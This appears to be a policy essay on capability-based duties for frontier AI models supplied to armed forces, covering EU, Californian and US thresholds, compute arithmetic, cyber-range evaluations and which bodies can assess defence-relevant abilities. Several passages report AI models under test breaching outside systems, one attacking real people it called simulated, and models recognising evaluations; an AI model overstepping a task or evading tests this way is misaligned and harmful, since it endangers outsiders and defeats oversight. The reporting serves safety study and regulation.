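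The clause covers only contracts between a federal entity and the developer, so read literally it does not protect a company that licenses Heron to a defence contractor holding the government contract. It also does not cover contracts with foreign governments. A Californian company that supplied the same model to South Korea's army and to Korean banks could get no exemption from either law, because South Korea's government is not a US federal entity and a model also sold to banks is not solely for defence. Jeon notes that the Korean Act also applies to foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or its users, so training the model abroad would not avoid the Act.

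Other American states can produce different results with small changes to these clauses. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers reworked to follow California's law, probably treats lawful federal activity in much the same way. The two provisions to look for in that Act and in Illinois's SB 315 are an exception for federal activity in the definition of harm and a clause under which the law yields to federal contracts. A state law with only the exception would still require the incident report in the Heron example, unless federal law overrode it. If a law had only the contract clause, the developer would have to count risks from the government's own use, but the state might not learn what happened on the classified network.

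An altered defence version raises a further problem in Korea. The army trains Heron further on secret reports and uses the result only for defence. If "developed" and "used" must both be exclusively military, the altered model stays under the Act because its weights have a commercial origin. If either is enough, the altered model is exempt while the original remains covered. The developer's assessment of the original would then not cover what the extra training added, and the Act would not require anyone to assess it. The Convention's looser wording makes it easier to exempt the altered model, because the army's fine-tuning is plainly a matter relating to national defence.

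The American agency rules have an advantage over the broader laws when a military tool moves to civilian work. Suppose a department takes an assistant built on Heron out of a classified intelligence system and uses it to decide benefit claims. The memorandum then applies to the department, which also ran the tool in the classified system, so its staff may already hold the clearances they need to read the old test records. In Korea the exclusion would also end, but a civilian company that took over the army's version could have the same trouble with secret training data as the police in the EU example. The American rules address whether the assistant is safe for its new job, but they place no duty on the developer to test what else the model can do.

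## How obligations based on model capability work

A law that makes developers test what their models can do, whoever the customer is, must specify five things: what triggers the duty, whom it binds, when it starts, what it requires, and who enforces it. Any of these can leave a military model outside the law's reach. The table compares two laws in force with the American order that preceded them.

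| Part | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 | US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Abilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 training operations; or designation by the Commission | A general model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Dangerous abilities, with 10^26 operations as a working threshold |
| Person bound | The provider, who supplies the model in the EU under its own name | The company that trains the model, with heavier duties for large companies | Companies developing such a model or planning to |
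| Moment | Notification before or during training; the other duties depend on the model reaching the EU market | From training onwards, including use inside the company | From the planning of the training run |
| Duties | Evaluate, mitigate, secure, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report critical incidents | Report training plans, protection of the weights and test results |
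| Enforcer | The Commission, through its AI Office | The state Attorney General | The Department of Commerce |

### From trigger to enforcer

Under European law, a model's level of capability triggers the obligations, and its total training compute is only evidence of that capability. A developer can contest this evidence when it notifies the European Commission. However, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue while its challenge is pending. The challenge cannot succeed on the basis of safeguards such as filters, because the model still carries the risk and safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce it.

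The obligations fall on the provider, even if another firm trained the model on its behalf. Suppose an American developer sells its model to an American contractor, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The developer is the provider unless it has clearly ruled out any use of the model on the EU market, in which case the contractor becomes the provider and must test a model it did not train.

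As for when obligations begin, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure, which describes delivery to an army's servers quite well. This weakens the argument that a model built for one customer never reaches a market, but it leaves open whether the military exclusion covers models. California's obligations do not depend on a sale. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, "catastrophic risk" includes risk from a company's development, storage or use of a frontier model as well as from its deployment.

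Delivery to an army affects the four European duties differently. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes evaluation as testing with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, all of which a developer can do before delivery. Mitigation continues in part, because refusals trained into the weights remain in the army's copy, while the developer's filters and monitoring may not. Security and incident reporting depend on the army once it holds its own copy, as with Heron on the classified network. A capability law therefore has most of its effect on a defence model before delivery, and a late trigger misses that opportunity.

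The EU's AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone the model duties. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective measures up to a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned model security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In California, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, but the law does not give that office a laboratory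 or the power to test models itself.

### Compute, designation and measured performance

Drafters favor compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts from the size of the model and the data. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable criterion for now. Estimates may be off by up to 30%.

The rules for counting computation matter as much as the threshold. The Commission's guidelines require a provider to count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. The provider does not have to count testing or, when it trains a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), the computation used to train the large model. A firm could therefore distil another company's powerful model and report a modest total for the new one. A firm that distils its own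 model probably gains less, because the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Designation lets the Commission reach a model below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The panel is new. Its members first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This route is weak for defence models because somebody has to know that the model exists and have some idea of what it can do, and outside scientists are unlikely to hear much about a model that a company built for one army.

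A trigger based on measured performance comes closest to the real concern, since it applies when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous. For example, US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmark of cyber ability to decide which models its voluntary review covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But someone must test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and a developer that runs the test itself has a reason not to try very hard.

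Under the EU Act, the Commission can add performance benchmarks to the compute presumption through secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a press report on an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

Measuring capability against the most advanced models also creates a problem. The Commission treats the threshold for "high-impact capabilities" as rising when those models improve. A developer that trains a model in 2028 could concede that the model gives real help with a nerve agent and still argue that it lags well behind the frontier. The model would be no safer than one with the same abilities that the Act covered in 2026.

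### The revoked American definition

Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its dangerous capabilities. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

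A model met this definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards meant to keep users away from the dangerous abilities. The Commission later made the same choice in its guidelines, and it works well for defence sales. When Heron's developer switches off a filter for the army, the model's classification under such a law does not change, because the model already had the dangerous ability, and the duty to report on it already applied, when the bank bought its copy.

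Developers could not confidently apply the definition to a model they had not yet trained, so the order added thresholds to use until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. These were 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *The LLM Mirage* criticises the order for using inputs as the trigger when its aim concerned effects. The criticism is fair, although the lower biological threshold shows that the drafters knew a specialised model could be dangerous at a thousandth of the scale.

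### A worked example

Suppose Heron's developer also trains a smaller model, Egret, with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (15 trillion fragments of words). For dense language models, in which every parameter works on every token, the Commission accepts a standard approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is a count of operations. For each token, a parameter takes part in roughly two when the model makes its prediction and roughly four when the algorithm works out the correction. For Egret:

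6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the European threshold and 36% of California's. The permitted error does not change the result, since an estimate 30% lower would still be about 2.5 × 10^25. Egret's developer must therefore evaluate the model for systemic risks if it sells Egret in Paris, but California does not count Egret as a frontier model. The example is realistic, since the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25.

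Suppose an army licenses Egret and trains it further on intelligence reports, using 10^23 operations. This adds only about 0.3% to the total, though by the same formula it corresponds to about 42 billion tokens. California's total is cumulative, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the new total of 3.61 × 10^25 is still far below the 10^26 threshold.

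European guidance would not normally cover the army's modification either. Under the Commission's indicative test, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Egret, that is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 120 times what the army used and would require training on about five trillion tokens. If the army did not know the original total, it would use a third of the general threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, still 33 times what it used.

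The one-third figure is a proxy for the broader principle that a modifier becomes a provider when it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small fine-tune that taught Egret to plan attacks on power grids might satisfy that principle while falling far below the one-third figure. In its FAQ, however, the Commission treats the figure as close to decisive. An army that kept the altered model to itself would probably not be a provider in either case, because it would not be placing the model on the market.

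The duties also depend on who does the training. If the developer fine-tunes Egret for the army, the Commission regards the result as the same model, so the developer must keep assessing it, subject to the argument over the military exclusion. If the army does identical work on its own servers, the developer has no duties for a change it did not make, and the army falls short of the threshold. The Commission justifies the threshold partly on the ground that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will affect the risk. But when the training data is secret, a provider can hardly foresee the effect of a small modification either.

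### Where the duty loses the model

A capability-based duty does not apply everywhere a model goes, though people often say it does. The Egret example shows one exception, and there are others.

Some models never reach a market. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that California's law expressly requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, while the EU Act does not mention internal use. The Commission's guidelines partly fill this gap by treating a model as placed on the market if its owner uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. That wording could cover a company that kept its best model to itself and sold an army only the model's analyses, though a company that used the model only to design its next one could more easily argue that it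 was not covered.

Tools are harder to deal with. Suppose the army connects Heron to a library of working exploits and lets it run commands on a network. The weights and training compute do not change, but the system can now do things the developer never tested. European law treats this as building an excluded defence system, not as changing the model. A conscientious developer would evaluate Heron with the tools customers are likely to add, but cannot test it with tools whose existence is classified.

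The duty also misses small, specialised military models, both because they use little compute and because they are not general. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include ones trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech, play games or model the weather. A model that only recognises tanks would also be outside the rules, whatever its scale. *The LLM Mirage* cites Ukraine's wartime use of models with millions of parameters, which are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models and run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. It also cites Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin made for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

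### Judging models by intent and effect

*The LLM Mirage* uses cases like these to argue generally against compute as a measure of danger. It contends that Washington never settled what its AI controls were supposed to prevent, so officials used a number they could enforce in place of a defined harm. Such numbers are easy to bargain over. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that used compute to control exports of advanced chips and model weights. Within four months it announced plans to rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Officials did not have to show that the dangers had changed, because the rules had never specified which dangers they were meant to address.

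There is some support for this in Europe. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. There was also a technical case for revising the threshold, which experts including Yoshua Bengio supported. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

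*The LLM Mirage* would replace compute with a definition of "AI weaponization". A system meets this definition if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it has the immediate capability to do so. Materially helping with either also counts. The word "immediate" excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets. This approach comes from international humanitarian law, under which weapons are judged by their effects and how they are used. For example, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.

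Evaluators would apply the definition by running benchmarks, each specifying its data, measure of success, operational setting and hardware. A chemical benchmark would test whether a model could design a new toxic molecule or a workable route for making one. A cyber benchmark would measure how long a model took to produce a working exploit. If evaluators found that a dangerous task was possible on mid-range chips, the government would tighten its thresholds.

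The definition is in one respect too wide to trigger a legal duty, because nearly everything an army buys is meant to give it an advantage over an enemy, and the paper expressly includes intelligence analysis and logistics. The part about intent has a different drawback. It depends on what the user is trying to do, which a defence exemption is meant to keep civilian regulators from examining. A capability law could borrow the part about immediate capability, which applies regardless of the developer's stated purpose.

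The small-model evidence is also a limited objection to evaluation duties, because evaluation is most useful for general models, which may have abilities that nobody asked for. An army that commissions a detector for enemy radar already knows what the detector does, and would learn nothing new by testing it for dangerous abilities. The Ukrainian and Chinese examples are good evidence against the paper's main target, which is the reliance on chip controls to keep adversaries from getting weapons.

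Defenders of compute thresholds also reply that compute only selects models for testing. This argument assumes that dangerous general models are more common above the threshold than below it, and that regulators cannot test everything. It does not require that 10^25 operations make a model dangerous. European law largely uses its threshold this way, since a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's definition allows neither, so it relies on the number more than a screening rule should.

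The reply works much better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. The developer of a large, harmless model has a clear reason to ask for release from the duties, but the developer of a small, dangerous one has no such reason to come forward, and may be forbidden to if its customer is an army. *The LLM Mirage* does not claim that compute is irrelevant, and it admits that developers can optimise for benchmarks and that a central evaluator can become a bottleneck. It differs from the defenders mainly in that it would use test results to set the compute threshold, while they would use compute to choose which models to test. A regulator could do some of both by regularly testing a sample of general models from just below the threshold, which would at least show whether the threshold was in the wrong place.

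## Whether dangerous capability exists before anyone chooses a use

A capability law can make a developer test a model before anybody has said what the model is for. Supporters justify this with an argument about timing:

1. Training produces abilities that nobody specified.
2. The same ability serves civilian and military ends.
3. People can copy a model's weights, or put them to a new use, after someone has declared a purpose.
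4. A model can cause harm before anyone deploys it.
5. Therefore someone must assess the model before anyone knows its purpose.

The conclusion applies only to assessment. Whether the same premises could justify stopping a sale to an army is a separate and harder question. Most recent evidence concerns hacking, because testers can safely let a model attack a simulated network but cannot safely let it make a nerve agent.

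### Abilities nobody specified

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a fictional company's network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model has standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

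In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to finish The Last Ones range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models.

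AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* put the number of completed runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions on how to reach it, and they devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools.

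This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can have a dangerous ability before any customer picks a use for it. It is weaker evidence that nobody specified the ability, because the tests do not show what the developers trained for. A company that trains a model to repair code should also expect it to find flaws that an intruder could exploit.

The tests show that even specialists cannot predict how far models' cyber ability will go. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In November 2025, AISI also estimated from past results that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

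The argument for early assessment requires only that a model's abilities exist before the first sale. That is true even of abilities the developer intended, and someone still has to measure how strong they are.

### From a range to a defended network

The Last Ones omits obstacles that an intruder on a real network would face. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

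Zero Energy was more realistic, with automated protection on its machines and signed or encrypted internal traffic. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists gaps that still remained. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. The fictional company had no security team, cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended.

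Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying the result is not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

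Results from tests on real software and hardware are also mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. The networks an army most wants to enter are probably among the better defended, so these results are stronger evidence of a danger to ordinary companies than of military usefulness.

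### One ability for both kinds of customer

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. The model found 271 vulnerabilities in version 150, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*, while an earlier model had found 22 in version 148. The comparison is rough because the models examined different versions. An attacker would want the same list of vulnerabilities. AISI also spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform for flaws. Its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

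Neither example involves an army, but a military hacking unit would start with the same search. In November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said China was the state best placed to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. China has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

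Civilian and offensive uses overlap most in finding flaws and less in the later steps of an attack. Once a flaw is found, Mozilla can repair its own code, but an attacker still has to get in, stay hidden and do something useful once inside. Staying hidden has some civilian use, because companies hire specialists to attack them realistically, but much less than finding flaws does. So the premise holds well for hacking in general and less well for particular skills within it. A developer can withhold an ability with few civilian uses from most customers without depriving them of much.

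### Copies and new purposes

A declaration of purpose is a promise about how someone will use a model, and it does not change the model's weights. An army that bought Heron, the model in the earlier example, to sort intelligence reports could ask it the next day, without any retraining, to look for flaws in an enemy's software.

The premise therefore holds for every model as a possibility. The likelihood of a new use depends on how the model is delivered, because a developer that keeps the weights can still cut off a customer's access.

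Other developers can also reproduce an ability without copying anything. Haigh cited AISI reporting that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months, and said that open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's would probably appear during 2027. AISI's internal evaluations in 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the shorter estimate did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in ability. If they do, one company's promise to sell only to a defence ministry will not keep the ability rare for long.

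### Harm during testing

In 2026, models under test reached systems unrelated to the tests. OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained access to its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates a July incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a hacking exercise that AISI had set it. In its reasoning, the model described them as simulated.

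No customer had chosen a use for the models in these exercises, so a law that regulated only uses would have had little to apply to. Testers also examine models that companies have already released, but a model can cause harm outside any deployment, whether or not it is already on sale elsewhere.

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to test whether only one of them behaved this way. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The low figures may make some models look better behaved than they are. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, so the researchers could not tell whether those models were better behaved or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because the model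 stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

These incidents are a problem for supporters of early assessment, because the models escaped during the kind of test that a capability law would require. A law that requires testing without saying how to do it safely could lead to more such incidents. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests without internet access, and a sensible law would require similar containment. As the NCSC said in its response to the incidents, detecting them afterwards is not enough.

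In October 2026 the American standards institute NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices that show what such precautions could look like. Developers are asked to assess the risk before starting a training run or an evaluation, as well as before deployment, and leadership should let the work begin only when it is satisfied with that risk. According to the National Law Review, the document also defines a "control incident", in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition does not mention a customer or a purpose. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's Nuala Polo complained that the government's plans for AI incidents still put no obligation on developers.

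### Capability with different tools and users

Critics of capability duties reply that a model has no fixed level of ability to assess. Its abilities depend on its tools, how people prompt it, how much computation they allow and how skilled they are. AISI's own work supports this. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the Zero Energy results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

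This is a good reason to distrust a reassuring result, since a model that fails a test may still succeed for someone with better tools. A worrying result is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the model can do at least that much. Under similar conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time at a task that GPT-6 Astra completed in every finished run, and supporting software alone is unlikely to account for the difference.

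The objection therefore affects how an assessor should report a result. "Heron can break into a network" is too vague. A useful finding would state the tools and budget, whether the model started inside the network, and whether anyone was defending the network. A model that keeps changing also needs more than one test, since the number of completed attacks on The Last Ones doubled between two versions of Mythos Preview.

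### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader objection in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. In their example, a model that writes persuasive emails lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because what makes a fraudulent email harmful is usually outside the text, in the recipient's circumstances or the attached link. They concluded that defences belong mostly outside the model.

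Much of this is right, and hacking provides some of the best examples. Mozilla searches for flaws as maintenance, but an intruder who runs the same search commits a crime. Horne expects more attacks because organisations have tolerated weaknesses for decades and AI lets people exploit them on a far larger scale. He does not think AI has led to new methods of attack. If he is right, repairing the networks would reduce the danger without any change to the models.

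But safety and capability can move in opposite directions, so it helps to assess them separately. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is more capable of cyberattacks than Sol and, by this measure, also harder to misuse. If an army buys Astra with some of the safeguards removed, it will still be more capable than Sol but may no longer be harder to misuse.

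People also need to know what a model can do in order to judge context well. The Zero Energy test used a fictional network and assumed no particular attacker, but the NCSC still used its result to advise British organisations to patch flaws within hours and to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

The email example also assumes a person with bad intentions, whereas the testers in AISI's incident gave Mythos 5 a legitimate exercise and the model went beyond it. When several models behave very differently in the same simulated scenarios, some of the difference probably comes from the models themselves, even allowing for those that recognised the test. The objection is strongest for misuse, but for accidents of this kind, safety seems to be at least partly a property of the model.

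### Unreliable and unlawful military use

The other main objection is that dangerous abilities exist but are not the source of most military harm. A targeting system that mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle can kill people even if it contains no information about nerve agents. So can a reliable system used by a commander who ignores the law of war. A capability evaluation would detect neither problem. Whether these cases make up most military harm is an empirical question, but they are plausibly the ones an army should worry about first.

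This is a strong argument for fitness-for-purpose testing and legal review. It does not show that capability tests are useless, because they address risks to a partly different group of people. If someone steals a military copy of a model and uses it to attack hospitals, the model's battlefield accuracy is irrelevant.

Danger can also come from unreliability and capability together. Mythos 5's attack was a failure of reliability, and it mattered because the model was capable enough to attempt something harmful. In a simulated replay, the model resumed its task from a summary of earlier work, to which Järviniemi and colleagues had added evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such changes, the model continued the attack in every sample they observed, although it often acknowledged when asked directly that the attack would harm someone real. After they added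 a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An army would want to know this before connecting such a model to its networks. Testing how accurately the model sorts intelligence reports, or asking it questions about right and wrong, would probably not reveal the problem.

### Assessing and restricting

With the corrections above, the premises hold well enough to support a duty to assess. Developers cannot predict a model's abilities precisely, many of those abilities interest both civilian and military customers, and declaring a purpose does not restrict how the weights can be used. Models can also cause harm even when nobody has put them to use.

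The early existence of an ability justifies early assessment only if waiting would make it harder to assess the model or act on the results. In practice waiting makes both much harder, because a developer cannot count on inspecting or recalling a copy that it has handed over. Running a test also costs little for a company that can afford to train such a model. A typical successful Zero Energy run cost $168 in computing for GPT-6.2 Astra, though building the range took months of specialist work. These are good reasons to assess a model before the first handover, and again when it changes significantly.

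A duty to restrict needs more support, partly because the ability is useful to civilians as well as armies. A rule that denied flaw-finding to everyone would take it from Mozilla too. Limiting the rule to armies would require regulators to distinguish customers by purpose, a judgment the argument leaves until later. Restrictions also may not last long if open models catch up within months. Even a short delay can be worth having, though. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a small group of large software companies so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

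Some narrower restrictions are still justified. The incidents justify rules about containing models during tests, and protecting the weights is justified because the weights are easy to copy. An assessment can also justify holding back a system that its developer cannot control, as Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has urged companies to do.

OpenAI's rule for its most serious level of cyber risk helps separate the two duties. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it judged the model without reference to any customer. If Heron's developer reached the same finding, the army and the bank would both have reason to want to know. The bank would probably want stronger safeguards, while the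 army might want the ability itself, and the finding alone would not be enough to decide whether the army should have it.

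## Who is competent to assess defence-relevant capability

If the law requires a model to be assessed before its first sale, it must also specify who assesses it. Competence to do this has several parts, and each body now doing the work is short of at least one. Supporters of a defence exemption say that civilian regulators know too little about war. Armed forces, however, complain that they lack AI expertise, and some of the best published evidence on models' hacking ability comes from a civilian body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

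### The parts of competence

The first kind of competence is technical skill in testing models, which includes reading the record of what a model did as well as checking the result. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books flights. Older tests checked only whether the final booking was right, so testers could miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking.

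Judging from a test result whether a model is dangerous requires knowledge of weapons and operations. A chemist can check whether a model's answer about a synthesis is correct, but someone who knows how weapons programmes fail is better placed to judge whether the answer removes a real obstacle to building a weapon.

Some of that knowledge is secret, so an assessor may also need access to classified information and secure facilities to use it in. The facilities also serve to contain the model. Even a skilled tester can fail at this, as AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 showed.

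Independence is harder to define because an assessor can be independent of one party but not another. It may depend on the developer for access to the model, on a customer who wants to use it, or on politicians who prefer a particular answer.

How much each part of competence matters depends on the capability being assessed. Technical skill matters most in cyber tests, where a simulated attack gives a direct result. Chemical assessments have no safe equivalent, so they rely more on expert judgment, some of it secret. Knowledge of operations matters most when assessing whether Heron sorts intelligence reports well enough for an army. The argument that civilians are not competent is therefore strong for fitness-for-purpose testing and fairly weak for cyber capability.

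| Body | Skill in testing models | Weapons and operations | Secrets and secure sites | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Power to run evaluations since August 2026, so a short record | Has to draw on outside experts | No right to member states' military secrets | Not a defence customer; part of the Commission |
| UK AISI | Strong published record in cyber | Strongest in cyber, with a security agency to interpret results | Contained test networks inside government | Publishes results; relies on developers for access |
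| CAISSI, the US centre | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, on a small budget | Relies on partners | Agreements allow classified testing | Answers increasingly to the White House |
| US National Security Agency | Leads a classified cyber benchmark, with no published scores | Strong in cyber, less so in chemistry or biology | Extensive | Wants to use the models it assesses |

### Civilian testers

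The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position because developers cannot refuse its evaluations, but its access to defence information is weak. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state refuse to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The Office could obtain test results from Heron's developer without being able to compel an army to explain what tools it planned to connect to the model.

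AISI has no comparable power over developers but a much better record as a tester. It ran the Zero Energy test. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and deals with real intruders, interpreted the result. This division of labour answers much of the objection about competence, at least for hacking.

The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute within the standards institute NIST and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because on 29 September 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

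Its test record was respectable by the spring, with more than 40 evaluations by May, when three more companies agreed to share unreleased models (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, which a capability evaluation needs, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Classified testing matters to the argument about competence because a government can give a civilian body clearances and secure rooms, but skill in testing takes years to build.

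The centre is short of money and has struggled to keep a director. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that the centre lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing.

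It has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House was informally running the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior officials would move there, under the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. But a finding awkward for the president's policy would then pass through the president's staff before anyone else saw it.

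The centre fills some of its gaps by working with contractors. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale AI ran about 30 models on the set. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

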